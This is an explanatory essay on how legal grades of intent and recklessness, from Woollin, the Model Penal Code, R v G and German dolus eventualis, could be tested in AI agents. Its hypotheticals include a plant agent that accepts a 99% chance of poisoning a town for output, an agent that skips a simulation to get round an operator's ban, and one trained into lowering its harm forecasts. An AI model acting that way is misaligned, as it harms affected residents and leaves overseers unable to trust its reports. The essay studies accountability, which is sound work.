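In his 1987 article *Oblique Intention*, the Cambridge scholar Glanville Williams argued that the side effect need only be certain if the person achieves what he is trying to achieve, so the chance that the whole plan fails doesn't matter. The Law Commission adopted this idea in clause 1(a) of its 1993 draft Criminal Law Bill, under which a person would intend a side effect if he knew that, in the ordinary course of events, achieving his actual aim would bring it about as well.

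The *Woollin* test depends on the chance that the act will cause death, and the 1993 clause on the chance that death will occur if the plan succeeds. Under the clause, a 40% risk of death can still be recklessness rather than intention. Suppose a man burns down his own warehouse for the insurance, using a method that is sure to work, and thinks there is a 40% chance that a night watchman is asleep inside. The chance of a death is still 40% if his plan succeeds, so he is reckless.

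The Law Commission later asked whether the 1993 wording was too narrow, and it would be in some cases. For example, a blindfolded archer might bet that he can shoot an apple off a boy's head, with nothing to lose if he misses, while being sure that he will hit the boy in the face. The boy would be unharmed if the archer succeeded, so the archer doesn't intend the injury under the 1993 clause, even though he knows it is virtually certain. The three-part definition in the 2005 paper avoids this problem by covering results that a person acts to bring about, knows are virtually certain, or knows would be virtually certain if his plan succeeded.

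| Case | Chance of death, given the act | Chance of death, if the plan works | *Woollin* direction | 1993 clause | 2005 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable bomb on a plane | About 100% | About 100% | Jury may find intention | Intended | Intended |
| Bomb with a 40% chance of exploding | 40% | About 100% | Not covered | Intended | Intended |
| Warehouse fire, watchman 40% likely to be inside | 40% | 40% | Not covered | Not intended | Not intended |
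| Blindfolded archer, if a hit is sure to kill | About 100% | 0% | Jury may find intention | Not intended | Intended |

None of these drafts became law. In its final report in 2006, the Commission returned to the common-law approach and asked only whether the defendant thought that the result was a virtually certain consequence of his action. That wording again doesn't cover the man with the unreliable bomb. Lord Bridge had considered a milder version of the problem in *Moloney*. He said that a man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape his pursuers intends to go there, even if it is the last place he wants to be and engine trouble might divert the plane to Luton. But a small chance of a diversion is much easier to ignore than a 60% chance that a bomb won't explode.

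Asking whether the plan could succeed without the death doesn't resolve every difficult bombing case, either. Lord Steyn discussed a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. The terrorist was probably not virtually certain that any such person would die, and his plan could succeed completely without such a death. Lord Steyn accepted that this might not be murder, but thought the result tolerable because a judge can impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

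### English recklessness after *R v G*

The warehouse owner's case falls under recklessness, which English judges have also redefined. From 1981, under *Caldwell*, a person who damaged property could be reckless without having noticed any danger, if the risk was obvious and he gave it no thought. The House of Lords abandoned this rule in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged eleven and twelve had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin, expecting the fire to go out by itself. It spread to the shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The boys were guilty under the *Caldwell* rule because an adult would have seen the risk, but the House of Lords quashed their convictions.

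Under *R v G*, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. The case concerned criminal damage, but judges now use this definition much more widely. The Law Commission's 2026 proposed test for reckless manslaughter has the same structure. The defendant must have been aware of a risk of death or serious injury, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances as he knew or believed them to be.

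The English definition of recklessness is a little wider than the Model Penal Code's, because the risk need not be "substantial" and taking it need not be a "gross deviation" from law-abiding conduct. Suppose a man drops a brick from a tower block for fun, thinking there is a one in five hundred chance of hitting somebody. If it hits someone, he is reckless in England, because he was aware of the risk and had no good reason to take it. Under the Code, his lawyer could argue that the risk was too small to be "substantial".

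### "Virtually certain" and "practically certain"

Neither the English phrase nor the Code's "practically certain" specifies a percentage. An estimate of 99% probably satisfies both, but no statute or leading case establishes this. The two phrases differ in how courts use them.

If jurors are sure that the defendant was aware the result was practically certain, the Code leaves them no further choice about the grade, but English jurors must still decide whether to find intention. The English direction also explicitly requires that the result was in fact virtually certain. The Code has no separate requirement for this, though one could argue that nobody can be "aware" of a certainty that doesn't exist.

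The Code and English law also label these killings differently. The Code's drafters distinguished the insurance bomber from a man who wants the passengers dead, even though both are murderers. English law calls both killings intentional if the jury agrees, so the verdict alone does not show whether the deaths were the defendant's aim or a side effect.

### The review of homicide law in 2026

The government rejected the Law Commission's 2006 proposals on homicide offences, saying the time was not right for such a large reform. In December 2024 it asked the Commission to review the subject again. A public consultation on the offences opened on 17 June 2026 and closed on 30 September, according to the Law Commission's project page, *Law of homicide* (2026). The Commission expects to publish a second consultation paper, on defences and sentencing, in summer 2027 and its final report in 2028.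 The government will then decide whether to act on the report.

The Law Commission provisionally proposes three tiers. First-degree murder would require an intention to kill and carry a mandatory life sentence. Second-degree murder would require an intention to cause serious injury and carry a maximum sentence of life. The third tier would be reckless killing, a category of manslaughter. The Commission's summary of the proposals uses "intention" throughout without defining it, although in 2025 the Commission invited evidence on whether the grades need statutory definitions.

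If the *Woollin* direction stays as it is, the new structure would make the jury's discretion more important. When a defendant didn't want anyone to die but knew that a death was virtually certain, the jurors may find that he intended to kill, which makes him guilty of first-degree murder with a mandatory life sentence. If they decline to find an intention to kill or injure, the most natural verdict is reckless manslaughter, two tiers lower. The gap between the two outcomes would have been smaller under the 2006 scheme, which put the more serious reckless killings in second-degree murder.

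## How could each grade be tested in an AI agent?

At Alistair Moloney's murder trial, the judge reminded the jurors that they couldn't take the top of a man's head off and see what he had intended, so they had to work it out from what he did and said. With software, investigators can sometimes open the algorithm and read what it predicted, as Hal Ashton of University College London points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021).

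Testing an AI agent for each grade requires definitions precise enough to check against the agent's forecasts and objective. Ashton took his definitions from statutes, cases and law reform drafts rather than psychology, so that a developer who follows them has some chance of agreeing with a court.

### Ashton's definitions

Ashton's definitions apply only to agents that can choose between actions, predict results with their own causal model, and prefer some states of the world to others. A program that acts at random to explore its surroundings doesn't qualify, because it can hardly intend results it is acting to discover.

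An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. As under the Model Penal Code, an agent can intend a result it is unlikely to achieve, and it also intends any step its plan requires to reach an intended result.

For oblique intent, the agent must directly intend something else and must regard the harm as almost certain. Ashton gives two ways of measuring this, and either is enough. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), writes them with a threshold *C* between 0 and 1:

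P(harm, given the action) > *C*

P(harm, given the action and that the agent achieves its aim) > *C*

Ashton applies the measures to the insurance bomber, whose unreliable bomb has a 1.5% chance of going off in this example. Only the second measure covers the bomber, which is the same result as under the Law Commission's 1993 clause.

In the plant case, both measures equal 0.99, because illness does not affect whether plan A reaches its 100 units. The agent obliquely intends the illness if *C* is 0.95 but not if *C* is 0.995. Ashton, like the law, sets no value for *C*, so whoever runs the test has to choose one and justify it.

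Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect than as an aim, because a program that concentrates on one outcome and lacks common sense may adopt careless policies that any human would reject as unforgivable. The point about common sense is less true now than in 2021, but in the plant case pursuing a single objective is enough to cause the damage. Oblique intent is also easier to prove, because on the first measure a court need only know that the agent had some aim, not what it was.

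The weak point in the definitions is the word "aims". Ashton counts an aim as implicit if the agent estimated that some alternative was less likely to cause the result. Plan B was less likely to cause illness, so under this clause the plant agent directly intends the illness, just as if it had set out to make people sick. The speeding driver would also directly intend to hit somebody, because he could have slowed down.

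Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts already do. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny that he aimed to hurt them. But that inference works because people seldom have any other reason to do so. The plant agent did have another reason, which was a gain of three units of output. Unless the clause is limited to cases where no other reason explains the choice, it removes the distinction between purpose and the lower grades.

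### Would the agent still choose the same plan?

A better way to separate aims from side effects is to ask whether the agent would still choose the same plan if the plan did not cause the harm (the counterfactual test). In the plant case, plan A would still yield 100 units without the illness, against plan B's 97. The agent would still choose plan A, so it doesn't intend the illness.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a mathematical version of this kind of test. As Ashton's companion paper restates it, the test is to guarantee the outcome under another plan, rather than remove it from the chosen one, and see whether the other plan becomes at least as good.

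Suppose the plane bomber values the insurance money at 100 and an afternoon's shopping at 1, and loses *k* if the passengers die. Planting the bomb scores 100 − *k*. If the money would arrive even if he went shopping, shopping would score 101 and he would not plant the bomb, so he intends the payout. If the passengers would die even if he went shopping, shopping would score 1 − *k* and he would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't intend their deaths. Side effects never count as intended on this account, so Ashton added oblique intent to it.

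Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition also requires an intended outcome to be the best one that the action could bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. A video recommender scored on watch time shows a user addictive clips to keep him watching. Occasionally he falls asleep with the app running, which scores even higher. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends him to "watch" only when he falls asleep, which it can't influence, and not when the clips hook him.

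Ward and colleagues keep the idea of guaranteeing the outcome but drop the requirement that it be the best. They represent the agent's situation as a diagram, with arrows from its decision to the events that the decision affects and on to its score. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from the decision, through the outcome, to the score. In the plant case, arrows run from the plan to the illness and from the plan to output, but none runs from the illness to output, so the agent can't intend the illness, whatever the numbers are.

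### The plant case with illness as a means

In a variant of this case, plan A has an advantage only because sick residents stop drawing water, which leaves more for the plant. Without the illness, plan A would yield 96 and the agent would switch to plan B, which yields 97. The illness is therefore a means to higher output.

This case differs from the original in the agent's model of how plan A produces its output. An investigator who saw only the agent's choice, its forecast of 0.99 and the two yields couldn't tell the cases apart. The agent's objective is also the same in both, and doesn't mention illness.

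The removal form and the guarantee form usually give the same result, but not always. In the next table, the amount of water the illness frees varies, and in one row only plan A can use that water. The figures leave out the 1% chance that plan A harms nobody and the 1% chance that plan B causes the illness; including them would change the scores by a few hundredths of a unit.

| Case | A | A without illness | B | B with illness guaranteed | Removal form | Guarantee form |
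|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| Water worth 4 units, usable by both plans | 100 | 96 | 97 | 101 | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Water worth 4 units, usable only by A | 100 | 96 | 97 | 97 | Switches to B | Keeps A |
| Water worth 2 units, usable by both plans | 100 | 98 | 97 | 99 | Keeps A | Keeps A |

The removal form gives the right answer in the third row because plan A would not beat plan B without the illness. It doesn't matter that plan B couldn't have profited from sick residents.

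The last row is harder, because the illness supplies two of the three units by which plan A is ahead, yet neither form detects it. For such cases, Ward and colleagues refine the test by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good. In their example, a woman gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough. The charity's newsletter, which also arrives after the donation, is left out because the set works without it. Suppose plan A's other advantage is a hotter reaction worth one unit. Plan B would score 99 with the illness guaranteed, 98 with the hotter reaction, and 100, the same as plan A, with both. The set must include both, so the illness counts as intended.

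### Trials on a game agent and a language model

All of this assumes that someone can read the agent's model and objective. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome in the agent's actual surroundings and watches whether the agent changes course. They prove that this version matches the one based on the agent's model if the agent finds the best plan under every such change and prefers its plan to the alternative only when the plan scores strictly higher.

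They applied it first to CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses obstacles to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. So the agent wasn't running right solely to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them, so it counts as intending to get the coin. Ward and colleagues admit a full test would check every bundle of outcomes, which isn't feasible.

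They then tried GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit when the user asked about breakfast. It stopped hinting when the user's message already mentioned a banana, but carried on when the message mentioned an apple. In another trial, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and then "banana", treating the first word as a means to the second.

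The method gave a misleading result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or the new wording may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. In either case, the added sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4. These were a few conversations with one model, so they show how the method is applied but not how often it works.

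### What counts as being aware of a risk?

The counterfactual test identifies purpose. Knowledge and recklessness depend on whether the agent was aware of the harm. "Aware" could mean that its model contains a probability of the harm, that it uses that probability in choosing, or that it states the probability.

An agent can have the relevant data and still be unaware of a danger. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that the robotaxi's sensors detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software classified the crash as a sideways collision. The robotaxi then pulled over, dragging the trapped pedestrian about twenty feet. Its model did not represent a person under the car, so it was not aware of that danger in any useful sense.

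Requiring the agent to use the probability, on the other hand, is too strict. Under that rule, no agent could be aware of a harm it gave no weight, so the plant agent's complete indifference would fully excuse it.

The sensible position between the two is that the agent is aware of the risk if its model contains the probability and the agent could have used it when it chose. An investigator can check this by changing only the objective. For example, the investigator could tell the plant agent to avoid making anyone ill. If it now picks plan B without gathering new information, it already had the information it needed.

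The probability an agent states when asked is the easiest evidence to obtain and the least reliable. A language model might give a figure of 99% because the question made it consider illness for the first time, or give a low figure that has little to do with how it chose. What an agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than its answers afterwards, though neither is conclusive.

Even a perfectly readable forecast isn't enough to establish recklessness, because someone must also decide whether the risk was worth taking. Ashton thinks this makes recklessness harder for programmers to prevent than intended harm. They need an outside standard of conduct and a ranking of harms by severity, since a 0.5% chance of killing someone is worse than a 0.5% chance of breaking a window.

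Suppose an agent takes a 0.5% risk of killing someone in each of a thousand independent decisions. The chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Each decision alone supports a finding of recklessness at most. But an agent that adopted the whole policy with that figure in its model would be close to practically certain that somebody would die, though not that any particular person would. Investigators therefore have to say whether they are grading one action or the policy behind it.

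A test for negligence has to establish what the agent should have predicted. Jurors can draw on their own sense of what an ordinary person would notice, but they have no such sense for software. Ashton, borrowing from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, suggests comparing the agent with what can reasonably be expected given the state of the art.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) makes a similar distinction for companies that rely on AI. A company is reckless if its validation records show that a system performs badly and it deploys the system anyway. It is negligent if it never built the checks that would have exposed the flaws. The payroll agent from earlier would show the equivalent of negligence if it deleted the folder with no procedure for checking whether another copy existed. If it had such a procedure and skipped it to avoid an awkward answer, that would be closer to wilful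 blindness.

### Where the tests fail

The simple counterfactual test fails when causes are redundant. Suppose plan A makes residents ill and also turns the tap water brown, and either effect alone would stop them drawing water. If only one effect is removed, plan A still yields 100 because the other keeps residents from their taps. Neither effect therefore looks like a means, although plan A would yield only 96 if both were removed. The guarantee form of the test does better. If plan B can use the spare water, guaranteeing the illness alone raises plan B's yield to 101, and the agent switches.

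But the guarantee form gives the wrong result for some outcomes that would happen anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. That is right for the user who falls asleep in front of his videos, but wrong for an assassin who shoots a man knowing that his partner will shoot if he doesn't. Ashton's definition covers the assassin because he aims at the death and could have chosen not to shoot.

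Other failures come from models that nobody can read. Programmers once built agents with explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that finding an intention in such an agent is straightforward. Modern agents learn to plan implicitly. Some never predict results and instead learn which actions tend to score well. A plant agent of this type would rate plan A highly without storing the figure 0.99 anywhere, so there would be no forecast to compare with practical certainty, even if the agent ran plan A every day and people fell ill every time.

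*Towards Responsible AI* deals with this by treating the agent as a set of rules for acting in a model of its surroundings, then calculating probabilities in that model. But the investigator builds the model, so its probabilities may not match the agent's. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts propose assessing the agent using only its behaviour, scored on five measures, such as how hard an action is to predict from the surroundings and how strongly past actions predict the next one. The scores might help distinguish deliberate action from reflex, but they largely don't depend on what the agent's goal is, so they can't separate a means from a side effect.

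A language model agent's objective can be just as hard to determine, because it comes from both written instructions and training, and nobody can look up the weight *w* that the agent gives to illness. An investigator can estimate *w* by changing plan B's yield. If the agent still chooses plan A when plan B yields 99.9, then *w* is below about 0.1, and the agent is close to indifferent. If it still chooses plan A when plan B yields 100.1, then *w* is negative, and the agent is giving up output to make people ill. This method works only if the agent chooses consistently and behaves the same way in tests as at work.

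### Operational Agency

The stand-ins that Mukherjee and Chang propose are meant for courts, which will often lack this kind of access. Operational Agency is a framework for examining an AI system after it has done harm, using records that the parties can obtain. It has a substitute for each of three things that courts normally look for in a person:

- **Intent.** The substitute is goal-directedness, which a court reads from the reward function, the coded objective or the goals implied by the training data. A reward for getting round copyright protection would be evidence of specific intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise engagement at all costs would suggest recklessness or negligence.
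- **Foresight.** The substitute is predictive processing. This includes risk scores and logged warnings, and also hazards described in the data on which the developers trained the system.
- **Care.** The substitute is safety architecture, such as filters, human approval and testing by people who try to make the system misbehave.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. It logs a high probability of copyright infringement and writes that it is proceeding because of its objective. The example matches the plant case, with copyright infringement in place of illness. Mukherjee and Chang then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved, and weight each link by how much it contributed to the harm. They use the graph to trace fault to humans and never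 assign any to the AI.

To test for care, they use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. In the plant case, the precaution is to run plan B, so plan A is careless if the illness counts as a loss of more than about 3.06 units of output. This is also how much weight the agent would have had to give the illness to switch to plan B.

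The stand-in for intent works less well. The plant agent's objective is to maximise output whether the illness is a side effect or a means, so the objective can't distinguish the two cases. The stand-in for foresight is also too broad when it includes training data. A large language model has been trained on text about almost every known hazard, which may show what its developers should have foreseen but not that the agent had a particular danger in its model when it acted. Risk scores and warnings from the time of the decision are much better evidence of awareness.

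The grades need increasingly different kinds of evidence as one moves down from purpose to negligence.

| Grade | Test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove the harm from the chosen plan, then guarantee it under the alternatives, alone and in bundles. If the agent switches, the harm was an end or a means. | The agent's causal model and objective, or the ability to rerun it in altered situations |
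| Knowledge | Check whether the agent's own probability of the harm, given its action, amounted to practical certainty. | Its forecasts from the time of the choice, and a rerun with a changed objective to check that it could use them |
| Oblique intention | Check that the harm was not an end or a means, and that the agent thought it virtually certain. Under *Woollin*, it must also have been virtually certain in fact. | The access needed for purpose and knowledge, plus an independent estimate of the true odds |
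| Recklessness | Check that the agent predicted a substantial risk, then judge whether running it was a gross departure from acceptable conduct. | Its forecasts, plus an outside standard of conduct and a ranking of harms by severity |
| Negligence | Check that the agent did not predict the risk, and that a reasonable system of its kind would have done so. | The information open to the agent, its training and testing records, and comparable systems |

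## Which grade fits an agent that predicts the harm and does not care?

An investigator with full access to the plant agent could run all these tests. The agent chose the dirty plan A, with its 0.99 chance of illness, over the clean plan B to gain three more units of output.

### Purpose and negligence

Purpose is the wrong grade because, as the counterfactual test showed, the illness contributes nothing to the plan.

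Describing the agent's conduct as "poisoning a town" doesn't change its aim, which was output. A prosecutor might still use that description to argue that the agent acted purposely. Under the Code, a person also acts purposely if it is his conscious object "to engage in conduct of that nature". But the same argument would make every side effect purposeful. The getaway driver's conduct would become "running a man over", and the Code's separate rule for results would have nothing left to govern.

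Negligence doesn't fit either, because the plant agent noticed the risk and put a number on it.

### How close to 1 is "practically certain"?

No statute turns the phrase into a percentage, but the Code's wording and the standard examples narrow the range.

The drafters would hardly have written "high probability" for facts and "practically certain" for results if they had meant the same threshold, so practical certainty must be more than a high probability. That rules out 0.8 and probably 0.9. The insurance bomber is the standard example of a man who kills knowingly, but detonators sometimes fail. If one in fifty does, he foresees the deaths with a probability of at most 0.98, and a threshold of 0.99 would classify him as reckless.

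The line therefore belongs somewhere between 0.9 and 0.98, and 0.95 is a reasonable working figure. Because the exact figure is a choice, reviewers should set it before they open the agent's log, or they will be tempted to pick one that gives the answer they want.

At 0.99 the plant agent is over the line, so under the Code it caused the illness knowingly.

Under English law the same forecast supports a finding of oblique intention if the illness really was virtually certain. Jurors could still decline to find intention, as they might for a father who throws his baby from a burning building to save it, but they are unlikely to do so for an agent that acted to gain three units of output.

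The agent might be practically certain that people will fall ill without being certain that any particular person will. If the town has 10,000 residents and plan A usually makes about 200 of them ill, the chance for any one resident is about 2%. That uncertainty doesn't lower the grade. A gunman who fires into a packed room doesn't know who will be hit either, and the Code treats a change of victim as immaterial.

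### The same agent at 0.30 and at 0.001

Suppose instead that plan A has only a 0.30 chance of causing illness and plan B carries no risk. The agent still picks plan A because it gives illness no weight. A forecast of 0.30 is far below practical certainty, so the candidate grade is recklessness.

The agent was aware of the risk and disregarded it, since its forecast of harm never entered the score. Whether the risk was unjustifiable is harder to decide. The agent's objective can't be used to judge this, because it gives harm a weight of zero and so makes every risk worth taking.

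The American Law Institute chose an external standard, which compares the actor with a law-abiding person in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and "the circumstances known to him". So the facts come from the agent's log, and a jury or reviewer has to judge how much the harm matters.

Plan A gains three units. At a risk of 0.30, that gain justifies the plan only if the harm from an outbreak of illness is valued at less than 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 units, a tenth of plan A's output. The reviewer has to decide whether a law-abiding plant manager would give a town's health so little weight. None would, so the agent is reckless.

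At a risk of 0.001, the break-even figure rises to 3,000 units, or thirty times plan A's output. If a unit is a tonne of fertiliser that sells for £500, that is £1.5 million, which is still rather little for making 200 people seriously ill. The risk then looks unjustifiable, although a defence lawyer could argue under the Code that one in a thousand isn't "substantial". That argument isn't available in English law, where recklessness doesn't require a substantial risk. If a unit is a batch of scarce medicine worth £50,000, the break-even figure is £150 million, and a careful manager might well choose plan A.

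In the medicine version the agent isn't reckless, even though it cares no more about the town than before. Indifference makes a choice reckless only if a law-abiding person would have refused the risk.

But only reasons the agent was in a position to have can justify the risk it takes. Suppose it sees "units" and has no information that they are medicine. The Code's test considers the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the actor, so the benefit to patients can't justify the risk.

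Reviewers would do well to use a risk limit that was set in advance, such as the level the plant's licence allows. People who set the limit after an outbreak will find it hard to disregard the outbreak.

As the predicted probability of harm falls from 0.99 to 0.001, the agent's grade drops from knowledge to recklessness, and perhaps to no grade at all, though its way of choosing hasn't changed. Under the Code, then, the grade describes a particular choice and is weak evidence of the disposition behind it. An agent with a clean record may be just as indifferent and have faced only safe choices.

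### Five thousand small risks

Small predicted risks add up, as they did for the agent that took a thousand 0.5% risks of killing someone. If the plant agent takes a 0.001 risk in each of 5,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one outbreak is again about 99.3%, and the expected number of outbreaks is five. It is harder to decide whether that cumulative risk amounts to knowledge.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, contrasts a driver who goes through a crossing knowing that he will hit a pedestrian with the owner of a large construction project, who knows from experience that some workers will get hurt even if she takes reasonable precautions. Both may be equally sure that somebody will be injured, but lawyers regard the driver as highly culpable and usually regard the owner as not culpable at all. Simons calls the driver's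 knowledge individualised and the owner's statistical, and he thinks the law is broadly right to treat them differently.

Neither the owner nor the gunman who fires into a packed room knows who will be hurt, so that doesn't explain the difference.

Scale is a better explanation. If the owner builds ten towers instead of one, she becomes much more certain that someone will die, but she is just as careful with each worker. The same is true of the plant agent. Over 5,000 actions, it gains 15,000 units and causes five expected outbreaks. Considering the actions together makes harm more certain, but the agent still gains 3,000 units per expected outbreak, the same as for a single action.

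Sometimes, though, it is clearly right to add up the risks of separate acts. If a man points a gun with a thousand chambers and one bullet at his prisoner and pulls the trigger 5,000 times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, he kills the prisoner knowingly. He can't claim that he only took 5,000 small risks, because he chose the whole series and had no decent reason for any single pull.

The Code leaves room for this. The American Law Institute defined "conduct" to include, "where relevant, a series of acts and omissions", though it did not explain when a series is relevant. A workable rule for AI agents would treat the series as one piece of conduct, done knowingly, if two things are true:

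- The agent chose the whole series at once, with the overall figure of 99.3% in its model.
- The individual risks were unjustifiable to begin with.

Under this rule, the fertiliser agent would cause illness knowingly if it adopted a standing policy of running plan A. If it instead made 5,000 separate choices, considering only the figure 0.001 each time, it would be reckless 5,000 times. The owner of the building site is neither knowing nor reckless, because each of her risks was reasonable. The rule makes knowledge depend partly on justification, which the Code's definition of knowledge doesn't mention, so the rule is a proposal for reviewers rather than a statement of the law.

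The 99.3% figure is correct only if the risks are independent. Suppose that plan A is harmless unless the town's water filter is broken, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has been broken all along. Five thousand actions then carry the same combined risk as one action, 0.001. An investigator therefore needs to know how the agent's model links the risks, as well as how large they are.

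The other complication is copying. If 5,000 copies of the agent each act once, no copy carries out the whole series, and none is close to certain that its own act will cause harm. But whoever approved the deployment may have known the combined risk.

### An agent that avoids making the forecast

So far the agent has always made a forecast. An agent might also arrange not to have one.

The human version is wilful blindness, as with the courier who never looks inside his suitcase. The leading modern American case is Global-Tech v. SEB, a patent dispute over a deep fryer. SEB held an American patent on the fryer. Pentalpha, a company in the Global-Tech group, copied the fryer and supplied the copies to Sunbeam, which sold them in the United States. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent, and had to show that Pentalpha knew about the infringement.

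In *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected a looser test under which deliberate indifference to a known risk would have been enough.

The evidence against Pentalpha met both requirements. According to the summary of *Global-Tech Appliances*, the company copied everything but the fryer's cosmetic features, and chose an overseas model it knew would carry no American patent markings. It also hired a lawyer to evaluate its product without telling him the design was a copy. Eight justices thought this was ample proof. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented because he thought wilful blindness is not knowledge and the majority had no convincing reason to substitute one for the other.

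According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before held that proof of wilful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge, and although the case was civil, the holding could extend to every federal crime that involves knowledge.

In the plant example, suppose the agent can run an emissions simulation before it chooses, and it already thinks, from past records, that illness is about 80% likely. If it skips the simulation, is it wilfully blind?

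Whether an agent that skips simulating the harm is willfully blind depends on its reason. An indifferent optimizer skips the simulation to save computing time, because no forecast of illness could change its choice. That falls short of the Supreme Court's second requirement for willful blindness, which is that the defendant take deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact.

Suppose the operators add a rule that forbids any plan for which the simulation predicts illness. If the agent runs the simulation, it must switch to plan B and get 97 units, but if it skips the simulation, it can use plan A and get 100. The agent gains three units by skipping the simulation, just as Pentalpha gained by withholding information from its lawyer.

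An investigator can tell the two agents apart by letting them run the simulation without using up their time or compute. The indifferent agent then has no reason to avoid it, but the agent dodging the rule still does.

Even so, wilful blindness wouldn't give the rule-dodging agent the grade of knowledge for the illness itself, because the illness is a future result, unlike the fryer patent, which was an existing fact. An estimate of 80% supports only recklessness, as it did for the payroll agent and the unpaid wages. An agent that looks and goes ahead therefore gets a higher grade than one that refuses to look, which creates an incentive not to look. Counting the avoidance against the agent when judging how far it departed from acceptable conduct would partly fix this.

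Ashton raises a more worrying possibility, that algorithms might avoid intending a result by misjudging its likelihood. This could happen without any plan to deceive. If developers penalise an agent whenever it logs a high forecast of harm and then acts, it might learn to act less often, or simply to forecast lower. An agent that learned to forecast lower would sincerely put the chance of illness at 5%. Like the courier who really believes that his suitcase holds books, it would not meet the grade of knowledge. Investigators could check for this by comparing the agent's forecasts of harm with its forecasts of neutral events that are equally hard to predict. If only the forecasts of harm run low, something in the training has biased them.

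### Indifference in German law

German law gives more weight to the attitude that the Code leaves out. It has no grade of recklessness between intention and negligence. Intention includes *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, and negligence includes conscious negligence, where a person sees the danger but trusts that the harm won't happen.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2020) distinguished conditional intent to kill from conscious negligence in a case about a street race in Berlin. A person has conditional intent if he recognises death as a possible and not wholly remote result, and approves of it or at least resigns himself to it for the sake of his goal. This holds even if the death is unwelcome to him or he is indifferent to it. If he doesn't accept the death and seriously, not just vaguely, trusts that it won't happen, he is only consciously negligent.

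The race took place shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016. Two drivers, whom the court calls H. and N., met at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, one of Berlin's main shopping streets. They ran two sprints of about 300 metres, both won by N., and then raced over 1.6 kilometres. H. was behind, in the weaker car. As he came out of a bend he saw a red light about 250 metres ahead, at a crossing where buildings hid the traffic from the right. He could still have braked, but he accelerated as hard as possible. He entered the crossing at 160 to 170 kilometres an hour, more than three times the limit, and hit a car that had a green light. Its driver died at the scene.

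According to *Developments in German Criminal Law*, courts in earlier cases like this had always convicted racers of negligent manslaughter and imposed short sentences. This time the Berlin Regional Court convicted both men of murder and sentenced them to life. The broadcaster DW reports that the BGH struck down that verdict in 2018, and that a second trial in 2019 ended with the same convictions and sentences. In 2020 the BGH upheld H.'s murder conviction. It quashed N.'s and sent his case back because the trial court hadn't shown that the two men had a joint plan that included killing somebody, or that N. could still have influenced the crash when he supposedly joined such a plan. According to the procedural history in the BGH's *Autorennen* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint in December 2022.

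Timing was part of the problem in 2018, because under German law a person must have the intention when committing the act that causes the death. Likewise, if the plant agent makes its forecast only after it has opened the valve and can no longer close it, the forecast has no bearing on its choice to open the valve.

H.'s best argument was that he was in danger himself. A driver who risks his own life probably believes that he will get through safely. The BGH accepted this as a general point but said that courts must look at the accident the driver actually had in mind. H. might have trusted that he wouldn't meet a lorry. The accident he had in mind was hitting the side of a car with the front of his own, which he thought would leave him with light injuries. He also considered himself a superb driver, but at that speed and with no view of the side street, he had no basis for trusting that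 he could swerve in time. The BGH accepted the trial court's finding that H. wanted to win so badly that he was ultimately indifferent to the other consequences.

The point about self-danger also applies to the plant. Suppose an outbreak would close the plant and reduce output by 50 units, and plan B carries no risk. Plan A then scores 100 − 50*p*, where *p* is the agent's forecast of illness, and it beats plan B's 97 only if *p* is below 0.06. An investigator who couldn't read the forecast could still infer from the choice of plan A that the agent thought illness unlikely. In the original plant case, illness doesn't lower the agent's score, so choosing plan A doesn't show that the agent thought illness unlikely.

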